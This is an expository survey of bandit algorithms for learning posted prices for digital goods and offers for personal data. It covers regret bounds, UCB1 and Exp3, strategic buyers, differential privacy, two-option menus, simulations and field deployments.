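# Bandit algorithms for pricing digital goods and personal data, and the incentives they create

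## Posted prices, unknown demand and the bandit problem

A seller who does not know what buyers will pay can use a bandit algorithm to learn a good price from their responses. The seller offers each buyer in turn a price, sees whether the buyer accepts, and uses the record of sales and refusals to choose the next price. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s and computer scientists since the early 2000s, often using songs and other digital goods as examples. A firm that buys personal data can use the same algorithms to learn what to offer when it does not know how much people mind giving up their data. In both cases, the buyers or data sellers may notice that their responses affect later prices, and may accept or refuse offers to influence those prices.

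### Goods that cost nothing to copy

A digital good, such as a song, an app, a dataset or the answer to a database query, is one that the seller can copy at almost no cost, though the first copy may be expensive to produce. One customer's use also leaves just as much for everyone else, a property economists call non-rivalry. Pei (2020), in *A Survey on Data Pricing*, treats these two properties together as a distinctive feature of information goods.

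The seller therefore can't use cost to set the price. A baker who charges less than the cost of the flour loses money on every loaf, but a seller of songs gains from any sale above zero. The stock also can't run out, so the seller has no reason to hold a copy back for a richer customer who might come tomorrow. That reason returns when the number of items is fixed, as in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues, 2011). When copies are free and supply is unlimited, revenue equals profit, and both depend only on the price. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a dataset can give its user a competitive advantage, so one firm's purchase can lower what the same data is worth to a rival. Demand for data may therefore change after a sale, even though supply is unlimited.

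A buyer's valuation, written v, is the most she would pay for the item, and only she knows it. A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, to which she answers yes or no. The demand curve D(p) is the probability that a buyer accepts the price p. If valuations are independent draws from one distribution, and buyers accept whenever the price is at most their valuation, then D(p) is the probability that v ≥ p. A seller who posts p earns on average, per visitor,

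R(p) = p · D(p).

Raising the price earns more from each sale but loses some sales. Suppose visitors' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the share who buy at price p is D(p) = 1 − p, and revenue per visitor is R(p) = p(1 − p). Revenue is highest at p = 0.5, where half the visitors buy and the seller earns 0.25 per visitor. A price of 0.3 sells to 70% of visitors and a price of 0.7 sells to 30%, but both earn 0.21 per visitor.

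The best single price, 0.5, earns the seller 0.25 per visitor. A seller who knew each visitor's valuation and charged exactly that would earn twice as much, because the average valuation is 0.5. At the single price, buyers keep 0.125 per visitor as surplus. The remaining 0.125 is lost because visitors who value the item below 0.5 don't buy it, even though an extra copy would cost nothing to make.

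### Learning by selling

A seller who does not know D cannot do these calculations and can only post prices and observe whether customers buy. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which a store sells an app or a song and each new customer sees a price, buys or does not, and never returns.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. An algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random reward, whose distribution depends on the arm and is unknown at the start. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked, not what the others would have given. In pricing, the arms are candidate prices, and the reward for choosing price p is p if the visitor buys and 0 if she refuses.

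In each round, the seller thus wants to charge the price that looks best so far (exploitation), but it can learn about other prices only by charging them (exploration), and most of those will turn out to be worse. Cutting exploration short is risky, though. Suppose valuations are again evenly spread, and the seller tries 0.3 on five visitors and 0.5 on five others, then keeps whichever price earned more. The better price is 0.5, but in about 35 cases out of 100 the five visitors at 0.3 will bring in more money, and the seller will settle on the wrong price for good.

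Pricing is somewhat easier than a bandit problem with unrelated arms, because a visitor's response to one price also reveals how they would have responded to some others. A visitor who buys at 0.5 would also have bought at 0.3, and one who refuses at 0.5 would also have refused at 0.7. Slivkins calls this partial feedback. The seller still doesn't learn whether the first visitor would have paid 0.7, whether the second would have paid 0.3, or exactly how much either valued the product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) places pricing among the bandit problems where such economic structure allows sharper guarantees than the general theory does.

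Even a seller that draws the right conclusions from its sales data can get stuck if it never gives up revenue to learn about demand. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller that knows one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, for prices between 0.5 and 1.5. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and about 1.33 under the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale.

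If the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first, the weighted average of the two is 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximizes expected revenue is exactly 1. At that price, sales come in at the same rate whichever curve is true, so the seller's beliefs don't change and it keeps posting 1. It forgoes about 8% of the attainable revenue if the first curve is true and about 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always picks the best price for the next sale, updating its beliefs correctly each time, can also drift into such a trap from different initial beliefs. Two modified versions of this policy escape the trap, and their total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive.

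### From Rothschild's seller to the idea of regret

William Thompson first posed the bandit problem in 1933 for medical trials, in which a doctor must divide patients between two treatments while still learning which one works. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a firm that does not know the demand for its product. The firm chooses repeatedly from a finite set of prices over an infinite horizon, discounts later profits, and follows the best possible policy given its initial beliefs. Rothschild showed that, in general, such a firm is not certain to ever learn the true demand.

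An unlucky run of refusals at the better price can lower the seller's estimate of demand at that price so much that another trial would cost more today than the information is worth in discounted future profit. The seller then stays with the worse price forever, which is the best choice given its beliefs. Later economists extended this finding to sellers who can choose any price in a range.

Economists mainly wanted to know what such a market would settle into. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm with a guarantee, preferably one that didn't assume the seller starts with well-founded beliefs about demand. Early work on digital goods concerned online auctions, in which buyers arrive one at a time and bid. *Online Learning in Online Auctions* (Blum, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) applied methods from online learning to these auctions and then to posted prices, where the seller learns only whether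 each buyer accepts. It obtained similar results for posted prices despite the more limited information.

In the same year Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton published *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, which most of the later literature builds on. In their model, a seller has an unlimited supply of an item such as a song, and each buyer wants at most one copy. According to *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the citation for a prize the paper later won, it was the first to consider regret minimisation in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information.

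Regret is the revenue that the seller loses, over T visitors, compared with posting the best fixed price from the start. If p* is that price and p₁, p₂, …, p_T are the prices that the algorithm actually posts, then

Regret(T) = T · R(p*) − [R(p₁) + R(p₂) + … + R(p_T)],

and theorems usually concern the average of this quantity over the luck of the draw. With evenly spread valuations, each visitor who sees 0.3 in place of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the regret. A seller who posts 0.3 to a hundred visitors and 0.5 to everyone after them has a regret of 4, whether a thousand visitors come or a million. One who never leaves 0.3 has a regret of 0.04 · T, which grows without limit.

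The second seller has learned nothing, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Researchers therefore look for pricing methods whose regret grows more slowly than T. If Regret(T)/T shrinks towards zero, the average revenue per visitor approaches R(p*), which is what a seller who knew the demand curve would earn. Regret of the order of √T, for instance, means a loss of about 100 over 10,000 visitors, or 0.01 each, and about 1,000 over a million visitors, or 0.001 each. Rothschild's seller stops exploring after a few bad draws and stays at the wrong price, so its regret also grows in proportion to T. Stopping that early is no longer justified when future revenue counts in full.

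If valuations are independent draws and the seller knows nothing about the individual visitor, no sequence of varying prices can do better on average than the fixed price p*, since each price in the sequence earns at most R(p*). A seller who knew each visitor's valuation would earn twice as much in the example. Using p* as the benchmark is more debatable when demand drifts or the seller knows something about each buyer.

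Kleinberg and Leighton proved upper and lower bounds on regret in three settings: all buyers share one valuation, valuations are drawn independently from one distribution, or an adversary fixes the valuations without seeing the seller's random choices. They showed that when valuations are drawn independently, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, according to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018).

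### Buying and selling personal data

The same firm often buys and sells personal data, and it may have to learn prices for both. A collector buys from data owners, the people whom the records describe and who lose privacy when the records are disclosed. A data broker sells to data consumers: companies, researchers or other institutions that want a dataset, a query answer or a model trained on the records.

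Selling data works much as selling songs does, except that it is less clear what the item is. Pei observes that people buy a film whole, but one data customer may want the sales records of women in one province and another may want the electronics sales of the Christmas season. A single purchase record may be worth nothing by itself, and customers usually want many records combined. The broker therefore has a great many possible products and must learn a demand curve for each.

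When a collector buys data, a higher price makes the owner more likely to accept. An owner with privacy cost c, the least she would take for her data, accepts an offer p if p ≥ c. If each record is worth w to the collector and F(p) is the probability that an owner's cost is at most p, the collector gains (w − p) · F(p) on average per person asked. With w = 1 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is (1 − p) · p, the same formula as before, and the best offer is again 0.5. A collector who does not know F faces the same bandit problem as the store, with offers as arms. Slivkins lists this version as dynamic procurement.

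The two trades are also connected. A broker can copy a record for free, but each sale has a cost if owners want compensation every time somebody uses their data.

### Why a single offer gets an honest answer

All of these calculations assume that people accept exactly when the price suits them. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's answers into trades and payments, and it is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting. Many natural rules are not truthful. For example, if a shop asked each visitor what a song was worth to her and charged nine-tenths of the answer, a visitor who would pay 10 would gain by saying 2.

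A posted price prevents this, provided that each buyer sees only one. The seller fixes the price before the buyer responds, so her answer cannot change it. If she values the good at 0.8 and the price is 0.5, she gains 0.3 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If she values it at 0.4, she would lose 0.1 by accepting, so she does better to refuse. Answering honestly is best in both cases, and she can work this out without knowing anything about the seller's algorithm or other buyers. Similarly, a data owner who receives one offer should accept if it covers her privacy cost and refuse otherwise.

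The seller's learning does not affect how a one-time buyer responds to a price. The price that the hundredth visitor sees depends on the answers of the previous ninety-nine, and her own answer will affect later prices, but she will not be there to pay them. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, prove this for a seller who meets two different buyers in turn. In equilibrium, each buys if and only if the price is at most her valuation.

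The result changes when the same buyer can return. Suppose a buyer values a daily data feed at 0.9 and will receive two offers, the first at 0.7. If she accepts, the seller will ask 0.7 again. If she refuses, the seller will infer that she values the feed at less than 0.7 and ask 0.4. Accepting both offers gains her 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Refusing the first and accepting the second gains her 0.5, so she does better by misrepresenting her valuation.

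The literature distinguishes myopic buyers from strategic ones. A myopic buyer accepts whenever the price is at most her valuation and ignores the effect on later prices. A strategic buyer chooses her answers to maximise her total gain over all rounds. If a buyer comes only once, she has no later prices to influence, so she behaves the same way whether she is myopic or strategic. A strategic buyer who returns can answer differently from a myopic one, and the revenue the seller loses to her is called strategic regret.

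### Differential privacy

Trade in personal data also needs a measure of how much a published result, such as a query answer, exposes one person. The usual one is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small factor. The lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy* state it as follows. Call two databases x and y adjacent if they are equal or differ by the presence or absence of a single individual. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

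Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

ε sets the factor, and δ allows a small additional slippage and is often zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without a person's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. If both were zero, the output could not depend on anybody's data and would be useless. Algorithms usually meet the condition by adding random noise to their results, and a smaller ε requires more noise, which gives more privacy but less accuracy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the standard account of the theory, and the US standards agency NIST issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) for practitioners. The definition also applies when the records are buyers' answers and the outcome is the next price. It then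 limits how far any one buyer can move that price, and so how much she can gain by falsely refusing an offer.

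## Learning one price for a digital good from sales and refusals

A seller of songs who meets each buyer only once can learn a good price with a standard bandit algorithm. The algorithm needs a finite list of arms, but a price can be any number between 0 and 1, so the seller first chooses K candidate prices, usually evenly spaced. A longer list is more likely to include a price close to the best one, but the seller then has more prices to test on the same number of buyers.

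### Two algorithms for choosing among K prices

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule picks the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. Chhabra and Das (2011), in *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions*, adapt its best-known version, UCB1, to prices. The seller shows each of the K prices to one visitor. From then on it posts the price j with the highest index

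x_j / n_j + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where x_j is the revenue from price j so far, n_j is the number of visitors who have seen that price, and n is the number of all visitors so far. After each answer the seller adds one to n_j and n, and adds the price to x_j if the visitor bought.

The first term is the average revenue per visitor at price j. The second is a bonus that shrinks as more visitors see the price and grows slowly while the seller shows other prices. Suppose a seller has sold 30 copies to 60 visitors at 0.5 and 12 copies to 40 visitors at 0.7. The averages are 0.25 and 0.21, and the bonuses are 0.39 and 0.48. The next visitor sees 0.7 because its total is higher, even though it has earned less per visitor. Rothschild's seller could abandon the better price for good after a few unlucky refusals, but with UCB1 the bonus of an abandoned price keeps growing until the seller tries it again.

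UCB1 relies on valuations being independent draws from one distribution. Suppose instead that an adversary knows the seller's algorithm and fixes the valuations in advance. UCB1 makes no random choices, so the adversary can predict every price and set each visitor's valuation just below it. The seller then sells nothing, while a fixed price of 0.5 would have sold to about half the visitors.

Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial rewards, gives each price a weight and chooses which price to post at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to the weights and a small minimum probability for each price. When a visitor buys, Exp3 divides the revenue by the probability of having posted that price. It credits the price with the result, and the price's weight grows exponentially with the credit. For example, if Exp3 posts a price of 0.5 with a probability of 10% and the visitor buys, the credit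 is 5. A visitor willing to pay 0.5 would be shown that price only one time in ten, so the average credit is 0.5, the revenue the price would have earned from that visitor.

### How many prices to try

Both algorithms have a regret of about √(KT) against the best price on the list, apart from logarithmic factors. For UCB1, a seller needs about 1/Δ² visitors to tell apart two prices whose average revenue per visitor differs by Δ, because the noise in an average over n visitors shrinks like 1/√n. Each of those visitors costs the seller up to Δ, so ruling out one price costs about 1/Δ and ruling out K prices costs about K/Δ. Prices within Δ of the best one cost at most ΔT in total, even if the seller never rules them out. The two amounts are equal when Δ = √(K/T), and each is then √(KT).

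The list itself also costs something, because the best price p* may not be on it. For any two prices p < p′,

R(p′) − R(p) = (p′ − p) · D(p′) − p · Pr(p ≤ v < p′) ≤ p′ − p.

When the seller raises the price from p to p′, it earns p′ − p more from each buyer who stays and loses p from each buyer who leaves. Revenue per visitor therefore rises by at most p′ − p, even if every buyer stays. With prices spaced 1/K apart, one of them lies at most 1/K below p*, so it earns at most 1/K less per visitor than p* does, or at most T/K less over T visitors. A price slightly above p* can lose much more. If every buyer values the song at exactly 0.5, a price of 0.51 earns nothing.

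Increasing the number of prices, K, reduces T/K and increases √(KT), where T is the number of visitors. Both terms equal T^(2/3) when K = T^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 visitors call for about 22 prices and give a regret of about 464. If valuations are evenly spread, the best fixed price would earn 2,500 from the same visitors. For a million visitors, the figures are 100 prices and a regret of about 10,000, and the best fixed price would earn 250,000. A seller who can't predict T can start with a short list of prices and restart with a longer one each time the number of visitors doubles.

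The same calculation works with Exp3, so the T^(2/3) rate also holds against an adversary. Regret here is the revenue lost compared with the fixed price that would have earned the most from the actual sequence of visitors.

### Why T^(2/3) is the limit

Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no seller limited to posted prices can guarantee a better exponent than 2/3 without assuming more about demand. The idea is to hide a slightly better price among many equally good ones. Suppose the share of buyers who would pay a price p between 0.5 and 1 is D(p) = 1/(2p). Everybody would pay 0.5, half would pay 1, and every price in the range earns 0.5 per visitor. Now divide the range into intervals of width w, choose one at random, and raise every valuation in it to the interval's top end. That top price now earns between w/2 and w more per visitor than the prices outside the interval. Demand outside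 the interval has not changed, so prices there give no hint of where the better one is.

The seller has to test prices inside each interval, and detecting a revenue difference of about w takes about 1/w² visitors. There are about 1/w intervals, so the search takes about 1/w³ visitors, nearly all of whom see a price that earns about w less than the best price. If the total number of visitors, T, is about 1/w³, the search uses all of them and the loss is about wT, or T^(2/3).

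The demand curve in this construction depends on T, so regret on one fixed curve might still eventually grow more slowly. Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026) show in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* that it mostly need not. For any exponent x between 1/2 and 2/3, they give a way to draw a demand curve at random, independently of T, so that any given posted-price algorithm almost surely has regret of order T^x for infinitely many T.

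### Demand with a smooth peak

Real demand curves are rarely so difficult. When valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1, revenue is nearly flat around the best price of 0.5, and a price of 0.48 or 0.52 loses only 0.0004 per visitor. Kleinberg and Leighton used this property to get a better regret rate. They assumed that the revenue curve has a single highest point strictly between 0 and 1, where it is smooth (twice continuously differentiable) and bends downwards (has a negative second derivative). According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, UCB1 has regret of order √(T log T) under such assumptions, with a constant that depends on the distribution of valuations.

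The improvement comes from needing fewer prices. The best price on the list now loses about 1/K² per visitor rather than 1/K, for a total of T/K². Learning also loses less revenue, because most prices on the list are clearly worse than the best and take few visitors to rule out. A price i steps from the peak loses about (i/K)² per visitor, and about (K/i)² in total before it is ruled out. Adding up these totals over all prices gives a loss of order K². The two losses, T/K² and K², are equal at K = T^(1/4), where each is √T. For 10,000 visitors, that means about 10 prices and a regret near 100.

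When revenue has a smooth peak, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T, because sales at the posted price can't distinguish two demand curves that cross there, a problem Harrison and colleagues described. Suppose two curves have best prices that differ by δ, and cross at the best price of one of them. At a distance x from the crossing, the chance of a sale differs between the curves by about δx, so each visitor provides information of order δ²x² and costs the seller about x² in revenue. Telling the curves apart therefore costs about 1/δ², whatever x is. If the seller doesn't tell them apart, it may lose about δ² on every visitor, or δ²T in all. With δ = T^(−1/4), both amounts are √T.

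The seller can lose more when revenue isn't smooth at its peak. Suppose a tenth of buyers have a budget of exactly 0.5 and the rest have evenly spread valuations. Revenue then peaks at 0.5 and drops abruptly just above it. It still falls at least quadratically on both sides, meaning that R(p*) − R(p) ≥ κ(p − p*)² for some constant κ > 0, but the nearest lower price on the list may again lose up to 1/K. The optimal rate under this weaker condition is T^(3/5), or about 251 for 10,000 visitors. Dai and colleagues prove that posted prices can't do better under this condition alone.

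A seller must choose K before it has the data to check for such a drop. If it assumes demand changes smoothly and tries 10 prices on 10,000 visitors, a drop in the wrong place can cost it up to 1,000, more than twice the 464 suggested by the cautious list.

### When all buyers have the same valuation

A seller loses much less revenue while learning if all buyers share one valuation v, because each answer then puts a definite bound on v. A sale at 0.5 proves that v is at least 0.5, and a refusal proves that it is lower. The obvious method is to halve the range with each offer, which finds v to within 1/10,000 in 14 offers. All 14 could be refused, and each refusal loses a whole sale, while a sale at slightly too low a price loses very little.

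Kleinberg and Leighton's search therefore approaches v from below. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) describes its steps. The seller keeps an interval [a, b] that contains v, initially [0, 1], and a step size ε, initially 1/2. In each phase, the seller offers a + ε, a + 2ε and so on until a buyer refuses. The refused price becomes the new b, the price one step below it becomes the new a, and the seller squares ε. Once the interval is narrower than 1/T, the seller offers a to all remaining buyers.

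With v = 0.63 and 10,000 visitors, the search runs as follows.

| Phase | Step | Prices that sell | Refused price | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | none | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.5625 and 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 0.6289 | 0.6328 | 0.6289 to 0.6328 |
| 5 | 1/65,536 | 71 prices up to 0.62999 | 0.630005 | 0.62999 to 0.630005 |

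The search takes 80 visitors, and the other 9,920 each pay 0.62999. The five refusals account for 3.15 of the total regret, which is about 3.5 out of an attainable revenue of 6,300.

From the second phase on, the interval is √ε wide at the start of a phase and has room for at most 1/√ε offers. Each sale loses at most √ε, so the sales in a phase together lose at most 1, and the refusal that ends the phase loses at most 1 more. The number of phases grows only like log log T because squaring the step shrinks the interval very quickly. Five phases are needed for 10,000 visitors and six for a million. Kleinberg and Leighton proved a matching lower bound, so no posted-price algorithm can improve on log log T by more than a constant factor.

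This rate holds only if all buyers value the song equally. If the first visitor values it at 0.4 and everyone else at 0.9, she refuses a price of 0.5, and the seller never offers more than 0.5 again. A returning buyer could refuse on purpose to keep the price down in the same way.

### Offering two options at once

When a seller posts a price p, each visitor's decision shows only whether her valuation is at least p. The seller can learn more by offering a menu of options, each of which gives the buyer the item with some probability q for an expected payment. A buyer with valuation v expects to gain qv minus the payment, and she picks the option with the largest expected gain or buys nothing. If the buyer's value is proportional to quality, q can also represent quality, so an option with a lower q could be a version of the song with worse sound.

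Suppose a seller offers a 90% chance of receiving a song for an expected payment of 0.45, or the song for certain at 0.51. A visitor who values the song at 0.4 would lose by taking either option. One who values it at 0.55 gains 0.045 from the lottery and 0.04 from the certain option, so she takes the lottery. One who values it at 0.7 gains 0.18 from the lottery and 0.19 from the certain option, so she pays 0.51. Visitors with valuations between 0.5 and 0.6 choose the lottery, and those with higher valuations choose the certain option. The seller earns the same on average as it would by posting a price of 0.5 with a probability of 90% and 0.6 otherwise, but it also learns which of three ranges each visitor's valuation is in.

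The extra information helps most when the seller compares two close prices. Suppose 50% of visitors would pay 0.50 and 48% would pay 0.52, and the seller wants to measure the 2% who would pay 0.50 but not 0.52, with a standard error of half a percentage point. With posted prices, the seller has to estimate two shares near one half and subtract one from the other, which takes about 40,000 visitors. With a menu, it can count the visitors in between directly. Because so few visitors are in this group, the count varies little, and about 800 visitors are enough.

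The inequality behind the T^(2/3) rate also guarantees that when two prices are close together and both earn nearly the maximum, few buyers have valuations between them, since otherwise the higher price would lose too many sales. Dai and colleagues built an algorithm on this fact. It runs in stages and halves a tolerance Δ after each one. At each stage it keeps a list of candidate prices that are at least Δ apart and earn within 4Δ of the maximum. It uses menus to estimate how many buyers have valuations between neighboring candidates, adds new candidates halfway between the old ones, and drops those that seem to earn at least Δ less than the best.

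If all the candidate prices lie in a range of width W, a stage takes about (W + Δ)/Δ² visitors, and the seller loses about Δ on each. In the worst case W is 1, so the stage loses about 1/Δ. With only T visitors, the loss also can't exceed about ΔT. These two limits are equal when both are √T, so the stage loses at most about √T. For better-behaved demand, near-optimal prices lie within about √Δ of the revenue-maximizing price. The first limit then falls to about 1/√Δ, and the stage loses at most about T^(1/3).

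One well-behaved class of distributions has a monotone hazard rate. The hazard rate at price v is the rate at which the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises, and in this class it never falls as v rises. For example, when valuations are evenly spread, raising the price by 0.01 loses 2% of the remaining buyers at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. A broader class, called regular, requires only that revenue be concave in the share of visitors who buy. The table lists the guarantees under each assumption, omitting logarithmic factors, with the value for T = 10,000 in brackets.

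| Valuations | One posted price | Two-option menu |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from any distribution | T^(2/3) (464) | √T (100) |
| Curvature condition only | T^(3/5) (251) | T^(1/3) (22) |
| Curvature and a smooth peak | √T (100) | T^(1/3) (22) |
| Monotone hazard rate | √T (100) | T^(1/3) (22) |
| Regular | √T (100) | √T (100) |
| Chosen by an adversary | T^(2/3) (464) | Open; √T with three options |

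When valuations are drawn independently, offering more than two options would not improve the exponents. Even if a menu has infinitely many options and each visitor's choice reveals her exact valuation, regret is at least of order √T in general and T^(1/3) for monotone hazard rates. Menus only speed up learning, because a seller who already knows the demand curve can't earn more with any menu than by posting p*, as Roger Myerson proved in 1981. Shiliang Zuo showed earlier in 2026 that two options are also enough for a returning buyer with a fixed valuation, even if the buyer is strategic.

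These results are about growth rates, and a real shop could not count on the numbers in the table. The proved bound for the general case multiplies √T by the fourth power of log T, which is more than 7,000 when T is 10,000. The bound is then far above 10,000, the most the seller could lose. The algorithm also gives the second price very little probability, 1/T² in the published version. With 10,000 visitors, a buyer has to choose correctly between options whose values to her differ by less than a hundred-millionth of the highest possible price. The argument would also work with a larger probability that shrinks along with Δ, but buyers would still have to notice small differences between lotteries, and the proofs do not establish whether real shoppers do.

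### Simulations

UCB1's guarantee is also of little use to a seller with few visitors. Chhabra and Das simulated a stream of 500 buyers 1,000 times for each of nine valuation distributions: three uniform, three exponential and three log-normal. UCB1 chose among 20 prices and learned slowly even in these simple settings. Exp3 did no better in any of them, and neither did CAB1, which restarts such algorithms with ever finer lists of prices. The test was lenient because the highest price was twice the true best price, which a real seller would not know.

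UCB1 learns slowly because the bonus in its index stays large for hundreds of visitors. After 500 visitors, each of the 20 prices has been shown to about 25, and the bonus at 25 visitors is 0.7. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price earns 0.25 per visitor and the worst earns nothing, so the bonus is much larger than any difference between prices. At that point UCB1 has posted the best price only about twice as often as the worst.

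Chhabra and Das compared UCB1 with two methods that start with some knowledge of demand. One still treated each price as a separate arm, but its initial estimates had low prices selling more often than high ones. The other, LLVD, assumed that the chance of a sale falls linearly as the price rises, so it had to estimate only the slope. LLVD beat UCB1 on all three families of distributions, although demand is linear only in the uniform case. In the long run, however, LLVD can settle permanently on a slightly wrong price if the true demand curve is not straight, while the bandit methods continue to improve.

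Later work uses the general shape of demand without assuming a formula for it. In *Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve*, the algorithm assumes that nearby prices have similar demand and that demand never rises with price. Averaged over three main valuation distributions, the best version earned 92% of the attainable profit after 500 consumers and 97% after 2,500. The assumption that demand never rises with price alone raised profits after 500 consumers by 20 to 26% for a UCB-type rule and by 9 to 13% for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random demand curve from those that fit the data and posts the best price for it. The method also did best when demand dropped suddenly at certain prices, as it may when shoppers look mainly at the first digit.

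Using the fact that demand can't rise with price helped most when the best price was near the bottom of the list. Revenue is price times demand, so a high price magnifies any error in the demand estimate. If valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and 100 visitors each are offered prices of 0.1 and 0.9, both demand estimates have a standard error of 3 percentage points, but the standard error of the revenue estimate is nine times as large at 0.9. An ordinary bandit algorithm keeps trying high prices because its estimates don't yet rule out that they are very profitable. An algorithm that uses the constraint on demand can drop them sooner.

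*Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* (Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy, 2019) differently uses the fact that demand falls as price rises. Its method divides customers into segments by their observed characteristics. A segment that buys at one price would also buy at any lower price, so past sales put upper and lower limits on the revenue from each price. The algorithm discards any price whose upper limit is below another price's lower limit. In a simulation calibrated to an existing field experiment on prices, the method raised profits by 43% during the month of testing and by 4% over the year. If profits are similar from month to month, the gain during testing is about 3.6% of a year's profits, so nearly all of the annual gain came from showing fewer customers a bad price during the test rather than from finding a better final price.

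### Tests with real customers

Companies that experiment on real customers usually limit the exploration. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* describes a method for a seller who may change the price at most m times and who knows that the true demand curve is one of a finite set. Its regret grows like the logarithm of T taken m times, so two changes give log log T. Regret grows this slowly in large part because the finite set rules out the hidden peaks that force regret to grow like T^(2/3). The deals site Groupon used the method, and a field study found a significant effect on revenue and bookings.

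In July 2018, Liu and colleagues began using reinforcement learning to set the real prices of thousands of products on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. According to Rawat, one version divided each product's past price range into K bins, like the arms of a bandit, and used revenue per visitor as the reward. The researchers first trained the algorithm on records of prices set by specialists and fixed rules, because learning from scratch on live customers would have lost money.

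*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) reports the largest recent test with published figures, which ran from 24 March to 18 April 2026 on about 280,000 items. The reported gains from prices based on a learned model of customers' responses were 1.16% in the value of goods sold, 1.70% in the number of purchases and 1.51% in commission. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes experiments of 4 to 10 days in several countries that consistently increased sales, revenue and profit. The company that ran them then used the algorithm for most of its automated pricing decisions in sales campaigns. Both papers compare one complete pricing system with another, so their results don't show how much a bandit's exploration contributes.

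*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) concerns a bandit for pricing holiday rentals, where property managers are reluctant to leave prices to an algorithm. The algorithm proposes a multiple of the usual price, and a person accepts or overrides it. In a study of 1,461 nightly episodes from a working rental business, the method started with historical data and had a revenue advantage within about 30 live episodes. That is far fewer than the 500 buyers who were not enough for UCB1 in Chhabra and Das's simulations, and the historical data probably account for much of the difference. Unlike a song, each night can be sold only once, so supply is limited, as in the setting Babaioff and colleagues study.

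## Setting prices when demand or the value of data changes over time

UCB1 weights a sale from the first day the same as a sale from yesterday. That makes sense while demand stays the same, but songs go out of fashion and location records go out of date. How much a seller loses when demand or the value of data changes depends largely on whether it can predict the change, observe it as it happens, or only infer it from later sales.

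### Buying data that loses value

In *Dynamic Privacy Pricing* (Lei Xu, Chunxiao Jiang and colleagues, 2017), a collector learns what to offer data owners who arrive one at a time, treating each candidate offer as an arm. The collector also has to protect the owners' privacy, which makes the data less useful by an amount that varies over time and that the collector can observe. An offer can therefore become less profitable even if owners accept it as often as before. *Data Privacy Games* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) also has a chapter on the subject.

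Suppose owners' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a record is currently worth w to the collector. A share p of owners accept an offer of p, so the collector earns p(w − p) per owner on average. The best offer is w/2, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when w falls from 1 to 0.6.

| Offer | Owners who accept | Profit per owner at w = 1 | Profit per owner at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
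| 0.3 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The fall in the data's value does not change the acceptance rates. A collector that has recorded these rates can calculate the new profits immediately, but one that has recorded only the average profit from each offer now has outdated averages. Suppose this second collector has made 1,000 offers at 0.5 and 100 at 0.3, with average profits of 0.25 and 0.21. After the fall, it has to make another 250 offers at 0.5 before the average profit at that price drops below 0.21, ignoring any exploration bonus.

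Xu and colleagues propose two policies based on UCB. The first counts how often owners have accepted each price. If they have accepted A of the N offers made at price p, the estimated acceptance rate is A/N, and a simple index of the UCB type would be

(w − p) · (A/N + √(2 ln n / N)),

where n is the number of all offers so far. The bonus applies only to the acceptance rate, because the collector already knows its margin w − p. The counts may still be thin where the collector needs them. While w is 1, a good policy makes most of its offers near 0.5, and an acceptance at 0.5 does not reveal whether the owner would have taken 0.3. The collector may have to explore around 0.3 after the fall, but it keeps everything it has already learned.

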